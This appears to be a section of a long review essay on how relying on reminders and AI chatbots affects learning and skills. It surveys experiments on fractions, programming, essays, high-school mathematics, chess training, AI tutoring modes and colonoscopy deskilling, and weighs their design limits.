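In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) asked people to copy a pattern of objects from one window into another. They couldn't see both windows at once, so they had to memorise several objects at a time or keep going back to look. The researchers varied how long it took to go back. When going back was quick, people looked more often and copied the pattern more efficiently, but they remembered less of it in a surprise test at the end.

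The test was a surprise, so nobody had a reason to memorise the pattern. Similarly, most people who copy a reference number from a letter are happy to forget it afterwards. Weaker memory is a drawback of offloading only if the person will need the information or the practice later.

*Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026) describes two experiments in which Craig Fellers and Benjamin Storm studied practice more directly. Participants worked on a word task while remembering two extra instructions, such as pressing the space bar when they saw a word with three syllables. Some had a reminder of one instruction in bold text and almost never forgot that instruction. All participants then repeated the task without reminders. Those who had used reminders remembered fewer instructions than those who had relied on memory from the start.

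Offloading may free some mental capacity, but people don't automatically use it for whatever else they have to do. In an earlier study by Storm and Sean Stone, people learned a second list of words better if they had just saved the first list to a computer, presumably because they could stop trying to remember it. But in Storm's experiments with Fellers, a reminder for one instruction did not help people remember the other, and in the second experiment it made them worse at remembering it.

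These results seem to conflict with the NeuroPage trials, in which people with head injuries kept most of their improvement after returning the pager. One reason is that Fellers and Storm's participants could learn to remember the instructions by practising without reminders, so the reminders replaced useful practice. The people waiting for a pager hardly improved in seven weeks without one, which suggests that the pager replaced little useful practice. People also used the pager for long enough to form habits, which a laboratory session doesn't allow.

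A reminder may weaken someone's memory if they would usually remember without it, because they lose some practice, but it may help someone who would usually forget to develop a routine.

### Removing a chatbot

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. Their chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, already had the on-screen problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the practice problems, the researchers removed the chatbot and gave everyone the same three test problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right. The table gives the average share of the test problems that people solved or skipped.

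| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer test problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems, but in the second experiment the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

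The first experiment had a serious flaw. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but participants in the AI group could pass this check by copying the chatbot's answers. As a result, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (these counts include the few who failed an attention check). They therefore compared almost the whole AI group with a control group that had lost its weakest quarter.

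The exclusions could have affected the result substantially. If none of the excluded people had solved any test problems, the averages for everyone recruited would have been almost the same, at about 0.55 in the AI group and 0.54 in the control group. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the first experiment cannot establish the size of the effect.

Liu and colleagues noted this problem and corrected it in their second experiment. Everyone first attempted three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who failed all three, about an eighth of each group. The gap then shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. A gap of 6 points means about one fewer problem solved for every five or six people.

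Removing the flaw is probably the main reason the effect became smaller, but two other changes may have contributed. The control group now had a sidebar with worked examples, which was removed at the same time as the AI group's chatbot, so both groups were interrupted. The three opening problems also gave the AI group some practice without help, followed by the correct solutions. The smaller gap seems to be real. Among people who had solved all three opening problems, those who then used AI solved 78% of the test problems, compared with 85% in the control group.

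In the reading experiment, participants compared pairs of short texts and answered multiple-choice questions about them. The AI group had a chatbot for five questions and then answered three without it. Slightly more people failed the opening question in the AI group than in the control group, so the researchers repeated the analysis without the AI group's two lowest scorers. The gap remained, at 0.78 for the AI group and 0.89 for the control group.

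The control group may have done better because it had just practised, and one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem. The AI group may also have become less willing to make an effort. Both explanations are more plausible than adults forgetting how to divide fractions after ten minutes with a chatbot. In all three experiments, about half of the gap in solved problems came from the AI group skipping more problems and the other half from it giving more wrong answers, although some of the people who skipped a problem would have got it wrong anyway. For reading, lower effort seems the better explanation, because most adults learn little about reading from five short questions.

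Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Getting quick answers may lead people to expect problems to take less time, so working alone feels slow. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they can do. The second reason fits the low confidence that Gilbert and colleagues found in their reminder experiments. Both reasons are guesses, because Liu and colleagues did not measure expectations or confidence.

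### Learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something for the first time. The participants were 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. All of them could search the web, and half also had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

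The programmers who had the chatbot scored 50 per cent on the quiz and the others scored 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The chatbot saved about two minutes on average, which could be chance, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the chatbot typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without the chatbot learned more because they had to work out what had gone wrong. This is a reasonable interpretation of the screen recordings, but the study didn't test it separately.

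Shen and Tamkin also told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone a flat $150, so it made sense to let the chatbot write the code. Afterwards, some participants still said they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. They did not endorse their reliance on the chatbot, even though they had chosen it freely half an hour before.

Another experiment had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI, and two-thirds of those did. All the students then took a test without AI. A week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

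The students allowed to use AI learned more. On the first test they scored 6.7 percentage points above the other group's average of 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, on an average of 49.5 per cent. Each gain is about 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. The essays they wrote a week later were also more relevant and better in style, although the difference in overall quality could be due to chance. More of them had cheated on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the immediate gain, but it doesn't explain their lead a week later.

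The results most likely differ because of what the chatbot took over. Shen and Tamkin tested people on the programming that the chatbot had done for them. Contractor and Reyes mainly tested students on facts and concepts, while the chatbot helped with the essay. The share of time students spent writing was 5.3 percentage points lower with AI, and the share they spent reading and searching was 4.4 points higher. For these students, offloading freed capacity that they used to study what was on the test.

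The same distinction applies to the student whose teacher set the insurance appeal as an exercise. If the assistant writes the letter, the student loses the chance to practise formal letter writing. But if the exercise is meant to teach how insurers justify refusals, the student might learn more by having the assistant write the letter and using the time to study the policy.

The students also had good reasons to learn. The researchers told them that learning was the main task, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a prize draw. They had few other ways to spend the time, and both groups studied for about the same amount of time. Contractor and Reyes warn that in ordinary life, students who use AI to finish early may learn less overall, even if they learn more per minute. The gains were close to zero for students in the lowest quarter by college grades or admission test scores, at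 a college where average grades were high.

People who haven't tried AI for a task may expect too much of it. Students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25 percentage points, about five times the real effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.8 points, close to the real effect.

Contractor and Reyes also combined their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments that later tested students without AI. On average, access to AI improved unaided performance by 0.18 standard deviations. The results varied widely, and the losses often came from experiments in which AI could do the practice for the learner, such as one by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Many of the gains came from systems designed to coach students, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. But it shows that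 people who lose the aid are not always worse off than if they had never had it.

### Taking answers and asking for explanations

Participants in the same experiment used the chatbot in very different ways. After the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group what they had mainly used it for:

| Reported use | Share of AI group | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
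| Getting answers | 61% | 0.65 |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 27% | 0.76 |
| Did not use it | 12% | 0.89 |
| Control group, for comparison | – | 0.77 |

People chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for hints may already have been better at fractions or more interested in them. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that answers are harmful and hints are safe.

The people who ignored the chatbot show why this is a problem. They practised alone, as the control group did, but solved 89% of the test problems, compared with the control group's 77%. Ignoring a chatbot can't improve someone's fractions, so these people were probably more capable or more motivated to begin with, and those who took answers were probably less so on average. The groups' scores on the three opening problems did not differ significantly, but three easy problems can miss a real difference in ability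 and are a poor measure of motivation.

The random assignment allows a rough correction. If the chatbot harmed only the 61 per cent who mainly took answers, it would have to lower their average by about 0.10 to lower the whole AI group's average by 0.06. That is slightly less than the 0.12 gap between them and the control group. But this calculation assumes that hints did no harm, which the experiment cannot show.

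Shen and Tamkin looked for similar differences by watching recordings of the programmers' screens. They found six patterns of use, each with its own average time and quiz score.

| How the programmer used the chatbot | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
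| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

Programmers who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Those who kept asking the chatbot to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, as one would expect if they were already struggling. Only two people got the code first and then asked about it, which is far too few to rely on, but they are interesting because they began in much the same way as those who had the AI do everything. If a larger experiment confirmed their result, an assistant could write the letter tonight and still teach something by discussing it afterwards.

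In the Middlebury experiment, about a third of the students who used AI had it do the work for them, and about half used it to support their own work, mostly by asking for explanations. Having AI do the work improved the first essay by 0.54 standard deviations, but a week later these students wrote no better than students who had not been allowed AI. They did not clearly learn less about the topic than the students without AI. Their later test scores were slightly higher, although this could be chance.

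To test whether the type of use matters, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) changed it by deducting points for help. The 124 participants put six objects in order by following five rules, and earned one point for each puzzle they solved. They worked alone, then had a 20-minute phase in which some could ask a simulated assistant for the correct position of one object, and then worked alone again. The researchers randomly assigned people to have no assistant, to lose 0.1 points per request, or to lose 0.18.

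People offered cheaper help asked for it about twice as often as people who had to pay more, averaging 6.7 requests against 3.3. After the assistant was removed, the number of objects they placed correctly per minute had risen by 1.32, compared with 1.66 for people who had paid more and 1.95 for people who had worked alone throughout. This order is consistent with help displacing practice, but the evidence is weak because the differences in both requests and improvement could plausibly be due to chance. In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had received cheaper help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had an assistant. The extra time would matter in a timed exam, but much less for someone writing a letter due in two weeks.

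Wu and colleagues also estimated each person's ability from their accuracy and speed, and modelled how it changed between the first and last phases:

expected change in ability = 0.67 − 0.53 × starting ability + 0.13 × share of time spent working alone

The quantities are in standardised units. Zero means the average participant for starting ability and the share of time spent working alone, and no change for the change in ability. Someone average on both of the first two measures was therefore expected to improve by 0.67. The negative number means that people who started with less ability tended to improve more. The last term means that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working alone before asking for help. The 95 per cent interval for this effect runs from 0.002 to 0.246, so it may be very small. The number of requests for help was not associated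 with improvement.

This might mean that people should try a problem before they get help. But participants chose when to ask, and those who were learning quickly may not have needed help until later. Wu and colleagues therefore call the result an association. An experiment could test the idea by making some people wait before asking.

### What the experiments leave out

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) contrasts controlled experiments, which can measure whether people learn but only on a small scale, with records of AI use, which cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned. The experiments also have more specific limits that matter for deciding how an assistant should behave.

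These experiments are very short. People in Liu and colleagues' experiments used AI for less than 15 minutes, and the programmers used it for about half an hour. Liu and colleagues warn that small effects could accumulate over years until they are difficult to reverse, but say nobody knows whether the effects grow or fade. They might grow because people lose more practice with every task they hand over, or fade because people notice the problem, as some of the programmers did, and start asking for explanations. Finding out whether people lose skills they have used at work for years requires other kinds of evidence.

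Most of the researchers tested people immediately after removing the aid, when people may do badly because they are annoyed, surprised or not yet used to working alone again. Giving the control group a sidebar of worked examples and then removing it only partly solved this problem, because losing a few examples is a much smaller loss than losing a chatbot that answers everything. Testing people again the next day would show whether the effect lasts. Contractor and Reyes waited a week and found that the better essays of students who had AI do the work did not reflect better writing ability.

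None of these researchers withdrew the help gradually. Their results show how people do when they suddenly lose access to complete answers, as they might during an outage, but not how they would do after an assistant had spent a month moving from full drafts to lists of steps.

Researchers also can't easily be sure that people worked unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the programmers in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people to work alone and marked decimal answers wrong to discourage calculators, but neither measure would prevent someone from opening another chatbot. Hidden AI use could make the measured effect too small or too large, depending on which group used it more.

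The biggest limitation for questions about executive function is that the researchers chose the tasks. Each problem appeared on the screen with clear instructions, and participants only had to respond. The adult with ADHD can write the appeal letter but can't get started on it, and in these experiments the researchers handled that step. Participants didn't have to notice that something was overdue, decide what to do first, or return to a task after an interruption of several days. Skipping a fraction problem when there is no penalty is also a poor model of giving up on an appeal worth a lot of money.

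The reminder research comes closest to testing everyday follow-through. Gilbert and colleagues' review describes an early version of the circle task in which participants could also earn small bonuses by remembering to visit a web page two, five and seven days later. People who did better on the circles tended to remember more of these visits. The correlation was small, but the circle task predicted the visits better than any other test the researchers tried.

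## Experiments that compare answers with guidance

Liu and colleagues could not show that hints are safer than answers, because people chose which to ask for. Two large experiments avoided this problem by assigning the kind of help at random, one in a Turkish high school over a semester and one with chess players over twelve weeks.

### Two chatbots in mathematics lessons

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots with nearly 1,000 students in grades nine to eleven. Each of the four 90-minute sessions began with a teacher explaining a topic and solving examples on the board. The students then worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook, and two of the three groups also had a chatbot. Finally, they put everything away and took an exam on the same concepts. The practice problems and the exam both counted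 towards their grades, so students had a reason both to copy answers and to learn.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. One, GPT Base, worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and gave students the answer when asked. The other, GPT Tutor, looked the same but had extra instructions hidden from students. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, explains that the instructions were to give step-by-step hints instead of answers, and that they included the correct solutions. According to Edutopia, teachers contributed a list of common mistakes and advice on responding to them.

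| Group | Practice score, compared with no chatbot | Exam score, compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are relative differences. A fall of 17 per cent would take a student from 60 marks out of 100 to about 50.

GPT Tutor avoided the harm but did not improve exam scores. Its students scored more than twice as well in practice as students with only a textbook, but about the same in the exam, though they thought they had done better. The students with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, although they had learned less. People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant is teaching them.

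The experiment is not a pure comparison of hints and answers, because GPT Base did not have the correct solutions. It was right only 51 per cent of the time, and students often copied its mistakes. Some may have done badly in the exam because they had practised the wrong method. Current models rarely make such mistakes in school mathematics, so a student today would see a correct solution, but might also rely on it more. The chatbot that Liu and colleagues used did have the solutions, and people still did worse after using it, so wrong answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

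Accuracy probably also explains much of GPT Tutor's lead during practice. If both chatbots had been accurate, students could have got a perfect practice score by copying from GPT Base, and students using GPT Tutor, which withheld answers, would have struggled to match it. The result therefore does not show that guidance generally gets a task done better than a finished answer does.

The study covered one school and one subject, and each exam came straight after the practice. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". A better tutor might improve learning as well as avoid harming it, and several later trials have looked for that improvement.

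### A button that shows the best move

Two of the same researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, then studied with Stefanos Poulidis what happens when learners decide for themselves when to get help. They recruited 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year. About half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. The players practised at home against a chess program and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

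The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the help the players received. In important positions, the platform alerted every player that there was a best move to find, without showing it. After the player moved, it either confirmed the choice or revealed the better move and explained why it mattered. The researchers randomly selected some players to also have a button that showed the best move at any time, along with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

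Players without the button improved their performance by 64 per cent over the twelve weeks, compared with 30 per cent for players with it, Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The players with the button did better in training games at first, but the others eventually caught up without it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap in unaided performance remained in follow-up tests weeks after the training ended.

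Even the players with the button improved more than club members who had not used the platform. This comparison is weaker because those members were not in the study and may have been less keen to improve. But it suggests that the button made good training less effective, not that it made anyone worse at chess.

Players with the button also completed 24 per cent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would reduce a gain of 64 per cent to about 49 per cent. Less practice would then explain a little under half of the gap, and learning less from each game would explain the rest.

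Asking for the best move harmed learning mainly in positions that were difficult for the player but within reach. It made little difference in positions that were easy or far beyond the player's ability. This pattern fits the idea that help does harm when it replaces useful practice, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the players chose when to press the button.

Poulidis and the Bastanis attribute the gap to the players' control over the help. But the group without the button never saw the best move before making their own, so the two groups differed in the kind of help as well as in who controlled it. A third group that saw the best move only when the platform chose would have separated these explanations. The experiment does show that adding answers on demand to a good system of hints and feedback can make people learn much less.

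### What people choose in the moment

The players knew the button was bad for their chess. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many said it took away their sense of accomplishment. They still pressed it about five times per game in the first week and eleven in the last.

The researchers asked players who had used the button what kind of training they would like in future. The most popular answer, chosen by 40 per cent, was training with no tips. Glessmer takes this to mean that they would rather not have the temptation. If so, some were willing to give up the useful alerts as well to be rid of the button.

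Strong chess players also relied on the button too much. The button reduced learning less for players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but they still learned less than similar players without it. An assistant therefore can't assume that a capable or keen user will ask for the amount of help that suits their goal.

People may also ask for feedback at the wrong times. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert analysed the records of 52,000 people on an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to seek feedback from an AI after doing well than after doing badly. Their play improved after feedback on failures and got worse after feedback on successes. The players chose when to seek feedback, so those who studied their failures may have differed from the rest in other ways.

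*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents a model in which access to AI can leave a junior researcher worse off even if the researcher never uses it, because the self-control needed to resist it takes effort. This contradicts economists' usual assumption that an extra option can't hurt because people can ignore it.

An assistant should therefore ask people whether they want to learn before the work gets difficult. A student could say at the start of an exercise, "Give me hints until I've tried twice," and the assistant could remind them of this when they ask for the answer. The student would still choose, but at a time when the answer is less tempting. Hamsa Bastani suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests per session. The chess experiment tested neither of these, nor whether people keep to a rule they set themselves.

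This reasoning applies only when the help undermines a goal the person has. The chess players had joined a training programme to get better at chess. The adult with ADHD has no such goal for tonight's appeal, so the chess results give an assistant no reason to withhold the finished letter.

### The assistance dilemma

A learner who gets too little help may also stay stuck, guess or give up. Koedinger and Aleven (2007), who studied computer tutors, used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of balancing giving and withholding help. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* quotes their view that neither side of the debate between direct instruction and discovery learning is simply right. The best amount of help depends on the lesson's purpose and how much the student already knows.

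Beginners often learn more by studying a complete worked solution than by trying to solve the problem themselves. They don't know which steps are worth trying, so searching for the right ones takes up most of their attention and leaves little for understanding the method. As people learn more, this advantage shrinks and can reverse, because someone who already knows the method gains more from using it than from reading it again. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. It doesn't appear in every experiment, but it is a good reason to think that some complete answers do teach.

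Solutions written by AI can work this way. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared mathematics help written by ChatGPT or by human tutors with no help, in a study of 274 participants. The learning gain was 17 per cent with ChatGPT's help and less than 2 per cent with none. The gains from ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help did not differ significantly.

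A student who has never seen an insurance appeal might therefore learn most from reading a finished letter about somebody else's claim and then writing their own. After three or four letters, a question such as "What reason did the insurer give?" would probably teach more than another example. An assistant that always starts with questions, or always supplies the letter, gives some students the wrong amount of help.

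How learners use help also affects how much they learn. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an older distinction between instrumental help-seeking, in which learners ask for just enough to continue by themselves, and executive help-seeking, in which they ask someone to complete the next step or the whole problem. Learners tend to learn less from executive help-seeking. The same paper cites a combined analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain their reasoning moderately improved learning. An assistant could do this after giving a complete solution, for instance by asking the student why the letter quotes the policy before the doctor's report.

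Researchers have begun to measure help in more detail than whether it gives an answer or a hint. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) looks separately at when a model steps in, how much it reveals, and whether its feedback supports the learner's reasoning or replaces it. GPT Base and GPT Tutor differed mainly in how much they revealed, and both responded only when the student asked. The alerts on the chess platform revealed little, but the platform controlled when they appeared.

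### Tutoring modes in commercial chatbots

Since 2025, ChatGPT has had a study mode and Google's Gemini has had Guided Learning. Both are meant to lead people through a problem with questions and checks of understanding instead of just answering it. At release, study mode consisted of written instructions to the ordinary model, much like GPT Tutor. OpenAI accepted in *Introducing study mode* that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes.

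OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Two groups had versions of study mode, and a third used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15 per cent higher. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, although technical problems had reduced the time some students spent studying with the tool.

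Google and Fab AI ran a larger trial of Guided Learning in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the classes using it gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the other classes, about as much as the college students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment gained from AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1 per cent.

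Students who were already good at mathematics gained more, possibly because a tutor that mostly asks questions gives beginners too little to work with. Google suspects that motivation, reading ability and experience with computers also matter, and the trial can't separate these explanations.

Google and the education company Eedi also tested LearnLM, a model Google had trained for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the trial, in which 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools worked through mathematics questions. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, they received a fixed written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it.

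| Help after a mistake | Corrected the mistake on the second try | Solved the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning because it shows how pupils did on a new topic before they received help with it. LearnLM did better there than the written hints. It led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may have been equally good.

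These three trials show that a tutoring mode can be better than web searches, standard lessons or fixed hints, so GPT Tutor's lack of a gain does not apply to all AI tutors. But none of the trials included a group with an ordinary chatbot that gives answers, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from guidance and how much from simply having a capable AI, which the college students had through ordinary chatbots.

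The trials provide even less evidence on whether people would keep a tutoring mode switched on. In Sierra Leone, 69 per cent of students in the Guided Learning classes used it for at least the requested 12 hours, but their teachers had built it into lessons. According to the report, voluntary take-up of new educational tools is often around 5 per cent. In OpenAI's study, where students' scores did not affect their reward for taking part, some used study mode much less than others. The chess experiment came closest to testing guidance when an answer is always one click away, and its players clicked for the answer more often as the weeks went on.

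Tutoring modes can also ask too many questions. The tutors who checked LearnLM's messages changed about a quarter of them. The most common reason, which applied to roughly one message in nine, was to stop the questions from exasperating the pupil. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer and, when LearnLM wanted to explore it further, replied, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" LearnLM got its good results with a tutor present who knew when to let a pupil go, and without one, some pupils might have disengaged.

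*HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that guides learners towards more specific requests for help while they solve problems. One participant liked the "middle ground", where they neither stayed stuck nor gave up on learning. But compared with a basic version, the tool did not significantly change how participants rated their own self-regulation, effort or help-seeking.

### From schoolwork to bills and reports

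Nearly all of these experiments involve school subjects or games. As in the laboratory, the participants did not choose the problem. The answer was usually clearly right or wrong, and the participants wanted, or at least needed, to learn. Very little of the work people bring to an assistant is like this.

Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, contrasts the mathematics experiment with a study of 5,172 customer support agents who received suggested replies from an AI during conversations. The agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average, and they seem to have kept part of this gain when the system was down. The suggestions were close to finished answers, but the agents could revise them and saw how customers reacted. Tsipursky proposes that this is why the agents learned from the suggestions, but notes that neither study tested the explanation.

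An experiment at Bocconi University used a task closer to writing a report, asking 1,053 first-year students to work on a real business problem. According to the university, some received training in causal reasoning, some could use ChatGPT, some had both and some had neither. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of their proposals, while the training broadened their ideas. These results are useful evidence of how students perform with help, but they don't show how well the students would write their next proposal alone.

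Some studies come closer to measuring executive function because they look at how students plan and monitor their own learning. *Phase-Specific Effects of AI in Self-Regulated Learning* combined 35 such studies and found a moderate overall benefit from AI, which was larger while students were doing a task than when they were planning it or reflecting on it afterwards. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* studied AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students that focused on strategy and reflection and did not let the AI supply answers. It concludes that such a programme can support students' control over their own learning, but calls for longer follow-up to see whether the benefit lasts.

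The finding that people misjudge what they have learned with help is the most likely to extend to everyday tasks, because nothing about it seems specific to mathematics. Someone who has submitted six good reports with an assistant may well overestimate how easily they could write the seventh without one.

The 17 per cent loss in the mathematics exam should not be applied to paying bills. Most adults who pay bills late know how to pay them, and payment takes a few clicks. Help with easy positions did little harm in the chess experiment, and by the same reasoning, an assistant that pays the electricity bill or sets up an automatic payment would take away little practice that the person needs. Late payers have trouble noticing the bill and getting started. The chess alerts are a reasonable model for help with this, because they drew attention to the right moment and left the move to the player.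 But both groups received the alerts, so the experiment doesn't show how much they helped. The NeuroPage trials are much better evidence for reminders.

Starting a report is harder to classify. A new employee who will write one every month can probably work out a structure with effort, and the chess results suggest that an assistant that supplies the outline every time could slow their learning. An experienced writer who has been avoiding a report for a week already knows how to structure one and may only need a first paragraph to react to. The experiments offer no evidence that providing that paragraph would make the next report harder to start.

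Questions could easily make this person give up. The pupils who lost patience with LearnLM were in a lesson, with a tutor watching the conversation, but someone at home who has finally opened the report can close the window when asked three questions about its purpose and audience.

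## Records and surveys of AI in everyday use

Hospitals, employers and AI companies have records of people using AI for real work, sometimes for months. These records can show what happens to skills that people have practised for years, which a short experiment with fraction problems can't. But researchers can rarely choose at random who uses AI, so other changes at the same time may explain the results.

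### Colonoscopies without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

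Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date determined whether doctors worked with or without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

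In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of six points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it. But the patients also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't explain.

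The results from the days with AI make this explanation more plausible. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, down from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. In a combined analysis of 20 earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the Polish doctors had only become less careful when the AI was off, their results with it should have been better than before. A change in patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI, but so would a loss of attention that affected every examination.

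Detection fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That may explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it explains the overall fall less well, because the researchers did not choose these centres on the basis of an unusually good autumn.

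Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. The researchers argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to rule out other changes over time, but it is an equally good reason to doubt deskilling. A drop in attention is more plausible and might be easier to reverse.

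In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may practise spotting them less and put more effort into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

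Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory test.

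| Doctors | Found at least one | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after it was introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | Adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, their detection rate was not significantly different from before they had it, after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, but the data don't rule out a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. They found no more polyps with the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

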